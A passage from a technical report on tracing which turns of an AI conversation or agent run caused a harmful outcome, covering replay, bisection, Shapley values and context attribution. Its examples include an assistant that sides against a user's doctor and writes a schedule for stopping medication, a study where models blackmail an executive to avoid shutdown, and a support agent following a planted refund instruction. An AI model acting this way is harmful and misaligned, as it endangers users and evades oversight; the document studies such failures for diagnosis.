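For reply 5, p₁ is 0.55 and p₀ is 0.15, so with 20 samples per point the standard error is about 0.14. A 95% range around an estimated difference of 0.40 would run from about 0.13 to 0.67. That is enough to show that reply 5 raised the risk, but not to estimate the increase precisely.

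Detecting smaller effects takes far more samples. User message 5, a question about whether the doctor has made a mistake, raised the probability from 0.10 to 0.15. With 20 samples per point, the standard error of that increase is about 0.10, twice the increase itself. Reducing the standard error to 0.025 takes about 350 samples per point, and an 80% chance of detecting the increase at the usual 5% threshold takes about 680.

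Replaying a long conversation from many points takes a lot of computation. Suppose a conversation has 200 replies and an investigator generates 20 continuations from the point before each one. Each continuation runs to the end of the conversation, so generating one from every point takes 200 + 199 + … + 1 = 20,100 replies. Generating 20 from every point takes 402,000 replies, plus almost as many simulated user messages. With 350 continuations per point, the number of replies passes seven million. Macar and colleagues call the amount of computation required the main limitation of their approach.

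A judge model that labels the 4,000 endings as harmful or harmless will also get some wrong. If it catches 90% of the harmful endings but flags 10% of the harmless ones, an effect of 0.40 will look like 0.32, and taking more samples won't correct the error.

Pooling neighbouring points can save samples. Du and colleagues calculated that, when the probability is near one half, 50 continuations per point can reliably detect only jumps of about 0.28 or more, and that detecting a jump of 0.1 would take about 392 per point. They therefore looked for long stretches where the probability stayed flat. If it doesn't change over 25 steps, all 1,250 continuations from those steps estimate the same probability, and a jump of 0.1 at the end of the stretch becomes detectable.

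Pooling suits long conversations better than short ones, which have few neighbouring points to combine. It also assumes that the probability changes in jumps. When Du and colleagues simulated a steady rise over five steps, their method attributed the rise to a single step 81% of the time.

### When bisection helps and when it misleads

Bisection also saves samples. The investigator tests the middle of the conversation. If harm is still unlikely there, the decisive turn must lie in the second half, and otherwise in the first. The investigator then tests the middle of that half, and so on. *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* (2024) used this kind of search to find the first error in a chain of reasoning. Eight midpoints are enough for a conversation with 200 replies. Taking 20 samples at each requires generating between about 4,000 and 28,000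 replies, depending on how early the decisive turn comes.

Bisection works when harm becomes likely at one turn and stays likely. In the medicine conversation, the probability of harm instead makes two equal jumps. It is 0.55 at the midpoint, just after reply 5, so it rises by 0.50 in the first half and by 0.45 in the second. An investigator who follows the larger rise should reach reply 5. But with only 20 samples per point, sampling error would send the search into the second half about four times in ten, and it would end at reply 10.

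Bisection can also miss a reply that raises the risk if a later one brings it back down, because the probability is then the same at both ends of that stretch and the investigator has no reason to look inside it. If the risk rises slightly with every turn, bisection will still return one turn, even though none stands out.

Shen and colleagues show how common the gradual kind can be. They studied failed runs by agents trying to fix real software bugs, and estimated the chance of success at different points in each run. They first ran 8 continuations from each checkpoint, with checkpoints usually five steps apart. Where the estimates at neighbouring checkpoints differed by at least 0.25, they bisected the gap. They then increased the number of continuations on each side of the largest drop to 32.

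A single step accounted for at least half of the lost chance of success in only 17 of 47 failed runs. In the other 30, the loss was spread over several steps. The step with the largest drop usually came early and often looked harmless. In one run, the agent's chance of success fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32 when it ran a simple file search, because it had started to look for the bug in the wrong part of the program.

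Each run took 331 continuations on average, including 55 that the researchers used to test labels from judge models. Even so, the procedure didn't reliably identify the exact step. When Shen and colleagues used their measured curves to simulate repeating it, it found the step with the largest drop in 28% of the simulations and came within three steps in 47%. They recommend relying more on the point of no return, after which the chance of success stays below a set level. The equivalent for a harmful conversation is the point after which harm stays likely. In the medicine conversation, the probability of harm stays above one half from reply 5 onwards, regardless of how the later risk is divided among the turns.

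### Turn Surgery

Li and colleagues' method, Turn Surgery, applies edited replay to conversations between a user and an assistant. Among the sharded tasks described earlier, the researchers found 977 cases where a model did well when given the whole instruction at once but badly when given it in pieces. They selected 237 of these cases, spread across five models and six kinds of task, before seeing any replay results.

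They then replayed each conversation once for every earlier reply, replacing only that reply with "Acknowledged". In each replay, they sent the user's recorded messages again, had the model regenerate the later replies, and scored the final one. This gave 1,440 usable replays, about six per conversation.

In 151 of the 237 conversations (63.7%), at least one replacement improved the final score. In two thirds of those 151, replacing any one of several replies helped, so the problem often couldn't be traced to a single turn. Among the 157 conversations with a pass-or-fail score, 76 changed from fail to pass after at least one replacement.

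However, replacing a single reply had no effect at 57.6% of the positions in a conversation, on average. It improved the score at 31.5% and lowered it at 10.8%. The influential replies did not cluster near the end. An edit's effect had a correlation of −0.005 with its distance from the final message and −0.139 with its relative position in the conversation. An investigator who reads backwards from the harmful reply and stops after a few turns could easily miss an influential one.

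The 63.7% figure probably overstates how many of these conversations had a harmful turn. All 237 had gone badly, so some would have gone better on a second attempt with no edit, and each conversation got about six attempts. If an unedited replay had a 10% chance of improving the score and the attempts were independent, 47% of the conversations (1 − 0.9⁶) would show at least one "helpful" edit by luck.

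Li and colleagues ran a placebo replay to check whether the gain came from luck in regeneration, though only on 40 conversations with one small model, Qwen3-14B. They compared each edited replay with a new replay that left the reply unchanged. On a scale from 0 to 1, editing raised the score by an average of 0.085 more than regeneration alone, with a 95% range of 0.027 to 0.154. Of 219 edits, 57 scored higher than the unedited replay, 127 scored the same and 35 scored lower. Across all 237 conversations, the average gain over the original score, without a placebo, was 0.148. Subtracting one average from the other wouldn't show how much of that gain was luck, because they come from different sets of conversations. But the placebo comparison does show that the edits raised scores on average, at least for this model.

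Single results were less dependable. The researchers took 60 conversations, chose the edit with the largest effect in each and ran it twice more at temperature zero. In 43 of them (71.7%), the edit had the same kind of effect (helped, hurt or did nothing) in all three runs. In the rest, running the replay again could have changed an investigator's conclusion. Choosing the largest first result also tends to favor results inflated by chance, which may explain part of the disagreement.

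Li and colleagues also looked for internal signals in Qwen3-14B that would identify the influential replies without replays. Within the same conversation, helpful edits changed the model's later internal state slightly more than edits with no effect. Other measures, such as how much weight the model gave to the edited reply, gave different results in different tasks, and none worked across all of them.

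All of this concerns tasks that a program can score. A conversation that ends in dangerous advice has no such score, and it may run for hundreds of turns, so it is unclear whether the same proportions would hold.

### What to put in place of the turn

The result of an edited replay depends on the replacement text. A *neutral replacement* such as "Acknowledged" removes the reply's content but keeps a reply in that position. It also shortens the conversation, which could itself affect the result. Li and colleagues tested this on 264 conversations by replacing all the earlier replies, once with a single "Acknowledged" and once with the word repeated to match the original length. The average gains were 0.069 and 0.068, so the change in length accounted for almost none of the improvement.

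Replacing a reply with neutral text removes its good content along with the bad. In a larger test that replaced all the earlier replies, the final answer improved by 0.223 on average on tasks that involved calling software functions and got worse by 0.133 on programming tasks. Of the pass-or-fail conversations that had originally succeeded, 14.7% now failed. So a change in outcome after an edit may mean only that the model lost work it needed.

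"Acknowledged" is also a strange answer to someone who asks whether their doctor has made a mistake. An investigator could instead insert the reply the assistant should have given, for example that nobody can judge a diagnosis from a chat. This tests whether good conduct would have prevented the harm, which may be what a court wants to know. But the new reply adds a warning as well as removing the claim about the doctor. If the schedule disappears with the warning but not with "Acknowledged", the warning made the difference. *ReplayRCA* (2026) applies the corrective approach to agents and scores a proposed replacement action by how often the agent succeeds in repeated replays.

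A correction might help wherever it appears, in which case its success would be weak evidence that the turn it replaced caused the problem. *PivotOPD* included a control for this. It forced the correct action at the step where an agent first went wrong and, for comparison, at a randomly chosen other step. In a conversation, an investigator could insert the same warning in reply 6 and see whether it prevents the schedule equally well.

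Handwritten replacements can also have little effect on what the model does. Macar and colleagues tested replacements in a fictional scenario where an AI agent learns that a company executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. Some models respond by blackmailing the executive. The researchers inserted sentences meant to discourage this into the models' written reasoning, such as doubts or ethical concerns. Sentences written by people, or taken from another model or context, mostly had effects close to zero. When the researchers had the same model generate many possible next sentences and picked one with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases the blackmail stopped entirely.

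This is probably because the model can easily ignore or correct text that doesn't fit what came before. A cautious reply written by an investigator might therefore fail to prevent the schedule, which would make reply 5 seem less important than it was. It would be safer to have the model generate many versions of reply 5 and use the cautious ones. This isn't always possible, because a model with a habitual fault may never produce a cautious version.

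The content of a removed turn can also reappear later. If the model repeats in reply 6 that the doctor was probably wrong, then replacing reply 5 has only delayed the claim. To deal with this, Macar and colleagues resampled repeatedly until the idea no longer appeared anywhere later in the text. They counted how many attempts this took and measured the outcome once the idea was gone. Sentences about the AI's own survival took few attempts to remove, and removing them barely changed the rate of blackmail. Sentences in which the AI planned the blackmail had more effect. In a chat, an investigator should at least read some of the replays to see whether the claim returned.

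Finally, an investigator can attribute the same words to a different speaker. Pakhomov and Nijkamp cite an experiment with maths and logic problems in which a wrong claim was moved, word for word, from the model's own reasoning to a message from a user, a tool or a stored memory. Models then openly corrected the claim 23 to 93 percentage points more often. In the medicine conversation, the same claim about the doctor might have less influence in a user message than in the assistant's own reply. Testing both versions would show how much of the effect came from the assistant being the one who said it.

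### What the user would have said

Edited replay keeps the user's later messages fixed, which can make the conversation incoherent. Suppose the edited reply 5 tells the user to discuss the diagnosis with the doctor. The user still reports cancelling the appointment in message 9 and asks for a schedule in message 10. A real user might have gone to the appointment and never asked for a schedule.

The replay therefore measures only part of the turn's effect. Pakhomov and Nijkamp make this distinction for agents. If an investigator edits the record an agent reads but leaves the files it has already changed as they are, the result is a direct effect of the record. The total effect also includes what would have happened to the files. In a conversation, the user takes the place of the files. With the user's later messages held fixed, the replay shows how reply 5 influenced the assistant's later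 replies, but not how it influenced the user.

That omission could be large in the cases that matter most, because bad advice does much of its damage by changing what people believe and do, and the recorded messages already reflect those changes. Those messages would keep pushing the assistant towards the schedule, so the replay would understate the effect of reply 5. The replay could also overstate the effect. A real user who was set on stopping the tablets might have argued with a cautious reply until the assistant gave in, whereas the recorded user doesn't argue because they never met resistance.

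Li and colleagues accept this limit and describe their results as conditional on the recorded messages. The limit matters less in their experiments than in the medicine conversation, because their users were language models passing on facts that would have been the same whatever the assistant said.

After one turn is changed, the user's recorded messages may no longer fit the conversation. A simulated user partly solves this problem. The investigator gives a second language model the conversation so far, perhaps with a description of the user, and asks it to write the user's response to the new reply. Resampling practically requires a simulated user because most continuations soon depart from the recorded conversation.

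Simulating the user introduces assumptions. A simulator that has the whole transcript may steer towards the user's eventual request for a schedule whatever the assistant says, while one that has only the opening messages has little information about the user. Neither experiences the physical effects of two days without tablets, so the investigator has to decide whether the pounding heart in message 7 happens in every continuation or only in those where the user skips doses. Reply 5 can affect the user's health only if the symptom depends on skipped doses.

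An investigator can check the user simulator by hiding the user's real messages one at a time and seeing how closely the simulator's versions match them. A close match would be reassuring, but it would test the simulator only on the conversation that actually happened, and the simulator is needed mostly to predict how the user would have responded to replies they never received. Logs from other users who did receive a cautious reply at a similar point could help test those predictions.

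The analysis is also worth repeating with different simulated users. Suppose reply 5 raises the risk by 0.40 with a user who tends to trust the assistant, by 0.25 with one who keeps asking for a schedule, and by 0.35 in an edited replay with the recorded messages. The size of the effect then depends on the user, but reply 5 raises the risk in all three cases. If it did so with only one of the simulated users, the investigator would need evidence that the real person was like that one.

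## When several turns contribute to the harm

Changing one turn at a time works well when a single turn caused most of the harm, but it can fail badly when two turns caused it together. Suppose that in the medicine conversation the assistant writes the schedule only if two earlier replies are both in the context: reply 5, which says the doctor has probably made a mistake, and reply 7, which takes the pounding heart as a sign that the medicine does not suit the user. These replies are *joint causes*, and replacing either one prevents the schedule. Each therefore has a measured effect of 1, and the effects add up to 2, although there was only one harm to explain.

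Now suppose that either reply 5 or reply 7 is enough by itself to cause the harm. Replacing only one of them changes nothing, because the other is still there. Both have a measured effect of 0, and an investigator who only replaced replies one at a time would conclude that neither mattered. These are *redundant causes*. They are probably common in long chats, since an assistant that has taken a position tends to repeat it.

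Joint causes can be detected by replacing one turn at a time, because several of these replacements each prevent the harm. Li and colleagues often found this pattern with Turn Surgery. Redundant causes show up only if the investigator replaces two or more turns in the same replay. A conversation with ten earlier replies has 45 pairs to try, and one with 200 has 19,900.

### The Shapley value

Lloyd Shapley, a game theorist, worked out in the early 1950s how to divide the proceeds of a joint venture among the people who earned them together. In a conversation, the replies take the place of the people and the probability of harm takes the place of the proceeds. Let v(S) be the probability of harm when the replies in the set S stay as recorded and the investigator replaces all the others. Start with every reply replaced, restore the recorded replies one by one in some order, and note how much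 each raises v. The *Shapley value* of a reply is its average contribution over all possible orders:

φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ_π [ v(P ∪ {i}) − v(P) ]

Here n is the number of replies, π runs over their n! orders, and P is the set of replies that come before reply i in π. The orders are used only for averaging and are unrelated to when the assistant wrote each reply.

With joint causes, v is 1 when both replies are in place and 0 otherwise, so whichever reply comes second adds 1. Each reply comes second in one of the two orders, so each has a value of 1/2. With redundant causes, the first reply adds 1 and the second adds nothing, so each again has a value of 1/2.

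Real figures would be less tidy. Suppose the probability of a schedule is 0.65 with both replies in place, 0.30 with only reply 5, 0.10 with only reply 7, and 0.05 with neither. Reply 5 adds 0.25 if it comes first and 0.55 if it comes second, so its value is the average, 0.40. Reply 7 adds 0.05 or 0.35, so its value is 0.20. The two values add up to 0.60, which is the rise from 0.05 to 0.65. Replacing one reply at a time would give effects of 0.55 and 0.35, which add up to 0.90.

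The Shapley value is the only rule that always adds up in this way, gives equal shares for equal contributions, gives nothing to a turn that never makes a difference, and produces values that add across separate outcomes. These properties make it a popular way to divide a total among contributors, but they don't establish that harm should be divided. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) applies it to blame within a group, and *SAVOIR* (2026) applies it to credit for the utterances in a dialogue.

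Another problem, in practice, is that some of the combinations in the average are conversations that would hardly ever occur. To estimate v with only reply 7 in place, the investigator replaces reply 5 but keeps reply 7 word for word. If reply 7 refers back to the doctor's mistake, it now refers to something the assistant never said.

### The degree of responsibility

In *Responsibility and Blame*, Chockler and Halpern define a cause's *degree of responsibility* as 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes needed before the outcome depends on that cause. Anything that is not a cause has a degree of 0. If a candidate wins an election 11–0, five other voters must switch sides before any one vote becomes critical, so each voter's degree is 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six voters who backed the winner has a degree of 1.

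With joint causes, the schedule already depends on each reply, so k is 0 and each reply has a degree of 1. With redundant causes, the investigator has to remove one reply before the schedule depends on the other, so k is 1 and each reply has a degree of 1/2.

| | Joint causes | Redundant causes |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of replacing one reply | 1 each | 0 each |
| Shapley value | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
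| Degree of responsibility | 1 each | 1/2 each |

The Shapley value, which is a share of a total, is the same in both columns, even though correcting one reply would have prevented the harm in the joint case but not in the redundant one. The degree of responsibility does differ between the two cases, but it isn't a share of a total, so if ten replies were all necessary, each would have a degree of 1. It is more useful than the Shapley value to an investigator who wants to know what would have prevented the harm. Courts have their own tests for multiple causes, which may not agree with either measure.

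The degree of responsibility is a rather coarse measure. It depends on the smallest set of changes that would make a cause critical and ignores how many such sets there are, as Baier, Funke and colleagues (2021) point out in *From Verification to Causality-based Explications*. Suppose reply 5 alone is enough to produce the schedule, while replies 3 and 7 are enough only together. Each reply becomes critical after one other change, so all three have a degree of 1/2. The Shapley values are 2/3 for reply 5 and 1/6 for each of the others, which seems closer to the truth.

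The definition also assumes that harm either happens or doesn't, but replays give probabilities, so the investigator has to choose a threshold below which harm counts as prevented. With the earlier figures of 0.65, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05 and a threshold of 0.50, replacing either reply prevents the harm, so both have a degree of 1. If the threshold is 0.20, replacing reply 5 is still enough, but replacing reply 7 alone leaves a probability of 0.30. Reply 7 then never makes the difference, so its degree drops to 0.

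Sometimes only one of two redundant causes produces the outcome. In a standard example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Billy's degree of responsibility is 0. Suzy's is 1/2 or 1, depending on whether the analysis may consider the odd possibility that Billy, a perfect shot, misses. Baier and colleagues describe a measure built on the Shapley value that gives each thrower 1/2. They see some reason to prefer it, since both throwers acted in the same way on the same information.

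Reply 5 may convince the user that their doctor is wrong, and reply 6 may then repeat the claim when the user already believes it. If either reply would have been enough on its own, replays that record only the ending can't show whether reply 6 deserves half the responsibility or none. The investigator would need evidence from partway through, such as a message sent before reply 6 in which the user has already made up their mind.

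Chockler and Halpern measure fault separately from these numbers, with a *degree of blame* that averages responsibility over the situations a person considered possible before acting. In one of their examples, ten marksmen shoot a prisoner, but only one has live bullets and nobody knows which. That marksman has a degree of responsibility of 1 and the others 0, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. In another example, a doctor prescribes a drug that kills a patient with high blood pressure. The degree of blame may be 0 if judged by what the doctor knew about side effects, but high if judged by what the doctor should have known. Anyone who assesses reply 7 must likewise choose whether to judge it by what the assistant took the pounding heart to mean or by what a competent adviser would have considered.

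### The cost of estimating Shapley values

Ten replies give 1,024 combinations of kept and replaced replies, and investigators must replay each combination enough times to estimate a probability. For 200 replies, the number of combinations has 61 digits, so investigators have to sample random orders of replies instead of testing every combination.

An error bound in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* (2019) implies that about 1,200 random orders are enough to estimate all ten values to within 0.1, with 95% confidence. With one replay for each step of each order, that is about 13,000 replays. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer may be enough, but halving the permitted error quadruples the number of orders required. For 200 replies, the same bound gives about 1,800 orders and 360,000 replays. An error of 0.1 would be useless in that case, because the replies'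 average share can't be more than 0.005.

To reduce the work, the investigator can group turns by what they assert. This is safer than screening replies one at a time and keeping only those with an effect, which would save a great deal of work but discard the redundant causes that made the Shapley value necessary. If replies 5, 6 and 7 all cast doubt on the doctor, the investigator can replace all three together and treat them as a single contributor. This doesn't show how much each reply contributed, but it detects their combined effect even when they are redundant.

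### Causal Agent Replay

Shah's Causal Agent Replay, published in June 2026, estimates both single-step effects and Shapley values by rerunning an AI agent. It treats the run as a *structural causal model*, a set of variables with rules for how each depends on earlier ones and on chance. Each action is a random draw that depends on everything the agent has read so far, each tool result follows from the action, and a scoring function turns the finished run into a number from 0 to 1. An intervention overrides one variable and recomputes the later ones by their usual rules. The tool offers five interventions, which are to redraw an action, force a particular action, change a tool result, edit the history, or switch to a different model from a chosen step onwards.

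Redrawing an early step also redraws every later one, so Shah places the fault at the latest step where a redraw still changes the outcome. In a demonstration, a customer's message to a support agent contains a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The agent finds the order, decides to give a refund, issues it, and sends the customer a polite message. By this rule, the fault is at the decision, one step before the refund.

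When two bad steps contribute equally to the harm, the rule still picks only one of them. If the harm requires both steps, redrawing the later one can still prevent it, so the rule picks the later step. If either step is enough to cause the harm, redrawing the later one can't help once the earlier one has gone wrong, so the rule picks the earlier step.

Shah therefore adds a Shapley estimate, which keeps some steps as recorded and redraws the rest. The method samples orders of the steps at random and estimates v(S) again each time the combination S comes up, because reusing a stored estimate would make the results look more certain than they are.

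To test it, Shah built an artificial three-step run that ends badly only if two particular steps both fail. The estimated values were 0.44 and 0.45 for those steps and about 0 for the third, and they summed to 0.909, compared with an exact total of 0.91. That total implies that a redrawn step fails 30% of the time, so both fail by chance in 9% of runs. On the same assumption, redrawing one step at a time would give an effect of 0.91 for the earlier step and 0.70 for the later one, which sum to 1.61, far more than the total of 0.91.

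In a second artificial run, one of the three steps was pivotal, and the rule for locating the fault found it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp note that Shah proposes reporting how often replayed actions match the recorded ones but gives no figure. The two artificial runs are good evidence that the calculations are right when someone already knows the causal structure. We don't know how well the method would work on a long conversation with a real user.

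### Loci and faults of interpretation

Replays may be unnecessary when the assistant's mistake was misunderstanding what the user wanted. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (Morosini, Sun and Perakis, October 2026) presents Loci, a method for this kind of failure. Loci represents the conversation as a series of *updates*, each of which rules out some of the things the user might want. When the user rejects the assistant's proposal, Loci estimates how likely each update is to have ruled out the right answer.

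Suppose a user wants a hotel, and the assistant has recorded that it must cost under £100, be near the station and have parking. Only one hotel on the list meets all three requirements, and the user rejects it, so at least one requirement must be wrong. Of the four remaining hotels, A and B fail only on price, C fails only on the station, and D fails on both the station and parking.

Loci gives each hotel x a weight by multiplying one factor per update:

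Lᵢ(x) = ρ if x meets requirement i, and (1 − ρ)q if it does not

ρ is the assumed reliability of an update, here 0.9. The error weight q, here 0.5, is the assumed chance that a mistaken assistant would have recorded this particular requirement. A hotel therefore gets a factor of 0.9 for every requirement it meets and 0.05 for every one it fails. With no reason to favour any hotel in advance, dividing each weight by the total of 0.12375 gives its probability.

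| Hotel | Fails on | Weight | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | price | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.327 |
| B | price | 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.327 |
| C | station | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.0405 | 0.327 |
| D | station, parking | 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00225 | 0.018 |

An update's score is the total probability of the hotels it excludes. Price scores 0.65, the station 0.35 and parking 0.02. The scores sum to 1.02, which is the expected number of wrong updates. The sum is slightly above 1 because two updates would be wrong if D were the right hotel.

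Price scores highest only because two of the four hotels fail on it. If hotel B had not been on the list, price would have scored 0.49 and the station 0.51, and Loci would have identified a different update in the same conversation. The result therefore depends as much on the list of possible intents as on the transcript.

Morosini and colleagues tested Loci on games of 20 Questions, in which they planted errors by applying the user's truthful answer to a different question. At the highest error rate, with a 50% chance of an error at each turn, Loci ranked a wrong update first in 74.4% of failed games. The best alternative, which counts how many candidates each update excludes by itself, did so in 62.8%. A random choice was right 54.9% of the time because so many updates were wrong. Loci's 74.4% was achieved with its reliability setting matched to the true error rate, which an investigator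 would not know. With reliability fixed at 0.9, the figure fell to 64.3%, only 1.5 points above counting. When each game contained a single planted error, counting did slightly better than Loci, at 73.7% to 71.9%.

The results for recovery are stronger. Loci removes an update with a high score, checks a middling one with the user, and leaves the rest alone. Morosini and colleagues tested this in free-form games where the small model Llama 3.1 8B played both sides. Across four subject areas, Loci needed 46 to 79% fewer extra interactions to reach the right answer than the best alternative in each area. Part of this reduction came from removing updates without checking them. When every method had to check each suspect update with the user, the reduction was 35 to 50%. When the researchers asked Llama to find its own mistakes, it needed 21.2 interactions on average, compared with 12.5 for Loci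 under the same checking rule.

Loci requires a finite list of possible intents that includes the right one, and the user's intent has to stay fixed. A hotel booking meets both conditions, but the medicine conversation meets neither, because nobody could list everything the user might have wanted, and what the user wanted changed along the way, partly because of the assistant. The trouble also wasn't a misunderstanding, since the assistant understood the user's request for a schedule.

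### Whether gradual harm has a decisive turn

Suppose that flattering replies slowly wear down a user's caution, and that harm follows once there have been six. If the conversation contains exactly six, replacing any one of them prevents the harm, so all six are decisive. If it contains eleven, replacing one changes nothing, so a search for a decisive turn would find none, even though this conversation is surely the worse of the two. As in the 11–0 election, each of the eleven replies has a Shapley value of 1/11 and a degree of responsibility of 1/6.

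A risk that rises steadily causes similar trouble. If the probability of harm goes from 0.05 to 0.65 in twelve equal steps, each step adds 0.05, and no sensible threshold would single out one of them. Gradual harm need not have a decisive turn, and an investigator who insists on naming one will choose arbitrarily. Such cases aren't rare, at least for coding agents. In the failed runs that Shen and colleagues replayed, the loss was more often spread over several steps than concentrated in one.

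Annotators also have trouble settling on a single step, partly because they disagree about what the agents should have done. For *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026), three experts marked every faulty step in 289 logs from teams of AI agents. They differed over which step caused the failure in up to about 60% of cases. In one example, an analyst expected the agents to search the web first, while another thought it acceptable to start by writing code. Such disagreements can arise even when the causes are plain, so the 60% figure is weaker evidence than the replays are that causes are spread across several steps. The researchers recommend keeping all the marked steps and ranking them by how many experts chose each one, which at least avoids forcing a single answer.

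For gradual harm, it makes more sense to find out how late a change of course would still have helped. Shah's option of switching models partway through suggests a way to do this. An investigator could let a more cautious model take over from reply 3, then from reply 4, and so on, with a simulated user responding each time. The new model writes every later reply, so a faulty reply that was replaced won't look harmless just because a later one would have caused the same harm. If taking over at reply 6 still prevents the schedule in most replays and taking over at reply 9 does not, the harm became hard to avoid somewhere in replies 6 to 8. It may not be possible to narrow that range to a single reply.

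## Measuring how much earlier text influenced a reply

Context attribution estimates how much each turn, sentence or word of the earlier text contributed to the model's likelihood of writing the recorded reply. This estimate is called an *attribution score*. Unlike a replay, which generates new replies and counts how often they end in harm, context attribution keeps the recorded reply unchanged.

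This usually costs far less than replaying, because the model doesn't have to write anything. It reads a context C followed by the recorded reply R, and in one pass it computes the probability of each token in the reply. Multiplying these gives the probability of the whole reply:

p(R | C) = p(r₁ | C) × p(r₂ | C, r₁) × … × p(rₙ | C, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁)

Even a predictable reply has a tiny probability. If a reply has 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.8, the probability of the whole reply is about 2 in 10 billion. Researchers therefore work with the logarithm of the probability, or score one sentence at a time.

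The text that led a model to make a statement may not support that statement, and *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) centres on this distinction. In the medicine conversation, the assistant wrongly took the pounding heart in message 7 as evidence that the tablets are unsuitable. A search for text that supports this conclusion would find nothing, but a good attribution method should point to message 7.

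### Leaving out one turn

The simplest method deletes one turn, recomputes the probability of the recorded reply, and takes the difference:

sᵢ = log p(R | C) − log p(R | C without turn i)

Suppose reply 10 contains the sentence "You can stop completely after week four", and the model gives it a probability of 0.50 given the whole conversation. The probability falls to 0.12 without reply 5 and to 0.27 without reply 7. With natural logarithms, reply 5 scores log(0.50/0.12) = 1.43 and reply 7 scores 0.62. A turn that made the sentence less likely would get a negative score.

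Deleting a whole reply leaves two user messages in a row, which is unusual input for a chat model. Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete the text but note that a placeholder would also work. A more serious problem is that redundant causes all score close to zero, as they do in replays that replace one reply at a time.

### Deleting random subsets

ContextCite gets around this by deleting many pieces of text at once. It splits the context into *sources*, usually sentences, and draws random subsets in which each source has an even chance of staying. For each subset it computes the probability p of the recorded reply and converts it to log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)). It then looks for weights w that predict the log-odds from which sources were present:

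log(p/(1 − p)) ≈ b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Here xᵢ is 1 if source i stayed in and 0 if it was deleted, and b is a constant. The weights are the attribution scores. ContextCite finds them by minimising the squared prediction errors plus a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values, a technique called the lasso. The penalty pushes most weights to exactly zero. This suits the problem because a statement usually depends on only a few sources, and it lets ContextCite use few subsets. In one example, 32 were enough for a context of 98 sentences.

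The invented sentence from reply 10 shows how the fit works if only replies 5 and 7 vary.

| Replies left in | Probability | Log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 7 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 5 only | 0.27 | −1 |
| 7 only | 0.12 | −2 |
| Neither | 0.05 | −3 |

A constant of −3 with weights of 2 for reply 5 and 1 for reply 7 reproduces every row (the penalty would shrink the weights slightly). The table also shows why the method uses log-odds. Deleting reply 7 lowers the log-odds by 1 whether or not reply 5 is present, so a single weight can describe its effect. No single weight could describe its effect on the probability, which falls by 0.23 when reply 5 is present but by only 0.07 when it isn't.

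Now suppose the replies are redundant, so that the log-odds fall from 0 to −3 only when both are missing. Leaving out one reply at a time gives each a score of zero, but the linear fit gives each a weight of 1.5. It gives the same weights if the replies are joint causes, so that the log-odds fall to −3 when either is missing. Like the Shapley value, the linear fit identifies both replies in each case but doesn't distinguish redundant replies from joint causes.

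Cohen-Wang and colleagues judged the scores by how well they predicted the effect of further deletions. With 32 subsets, ContextCite matched or beat leave-one-out, gradients, attention and a measure of text similarity on three sets of questions and news summaries. When the researchers planted a misleading instruction in the context, ContextCite ranked it first more than 95% of the time. These tests used documents, which stay more coherent after deletions than a conversation does, because deleting half the turns of a conversation leaves many answers without their questions.

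### Gradients

A language model converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The *gradient* measures how quickly the log-probability of the reply would change if those numbers changed slightly, and a single backward calculation through the model provides it for every token. One common score for a turn adds up the sizes of these gradients:

gᵢ = Σⱼ ‖∂ log p(R | C) / ∂eⱼ‖₁

The sum runs over the tokens j in turn i, eⱼ is the embedding of token j, and the double bars mean the sum of the absolute values of a vector's entries. A variant called gradient × input multiplies each gradient by the token's embedding.

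A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change, so it can misjudge the effect of deleting a whole turn. Suppose the log-probability of a reply depends on x, the strength of the claim that the doctor was wrong. It rises steadily by 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then levels off. At x = 2 the gradient is zero, but removing the claim would lower the log-probability by 1.

*Integrated gradients* deal with this by averaging the gradient along a path from a blank baseline x′ to the real input x:

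IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

F is the log-probability of the reply, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so it averages 0.5. Multiplying this average by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full effect. The scores for all inputs add up to the difference between F at the real input and F at the baseline. But the usual baseline sets every embedding to zero, which doesn't correspond to any text, so the scores partly reflect how the model handles a meaningless input.

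### Attention weights

As a model processes each token, it draws information from earlier tokens in proportion to *attention weights*. It calculates them many times over, in separate units called heads, which sit in a stack of layers. Within one head, the weight on earlier token j is

aⱼ = exp(βⱼ) / Σᵢ exp(βᵢ)

where βⱼ measures how well token j matches what the head is looking up. The weights always sum to 1. The simplest attention score for a turn averages them over all heads, all layers and all tokens of the reply, which takes one pass.

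*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) identifies two reasons why this average is unreliable. Within a passage, the weight is concentrated on a few tokens, such as full stops, and averaging it with the rest dilutes it. The weight is also split when several passages support the same reply. If exp(β) is 9 for one relevant token and the others total 1, the relevant token gets 90% of the weight. With a second, equally relevant token, each gets 9/19, or 47%. If an assistant repeats a mistake in several replies, each of those replies could therefore look less important.

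AttnTrace averages only the five highest attention weights in each passage. It also repeats the calculation on 30 random subsets, each containing 40% of the passages, so that competing passages appear together less often. *Learning to Attribute with Attention* (2025) instead learns how much each attention head should count by training on the measured effects of deletions.

A high attention weight shows that information could flow from one token to another, but not that it changed the reply. In the ContextCite tests, attention weights alone performed almost as well as ContextCite on one small model, Llama-3-8B, but much worse on another, Phi-3-mini.

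### Accuracy and cost on long contexts

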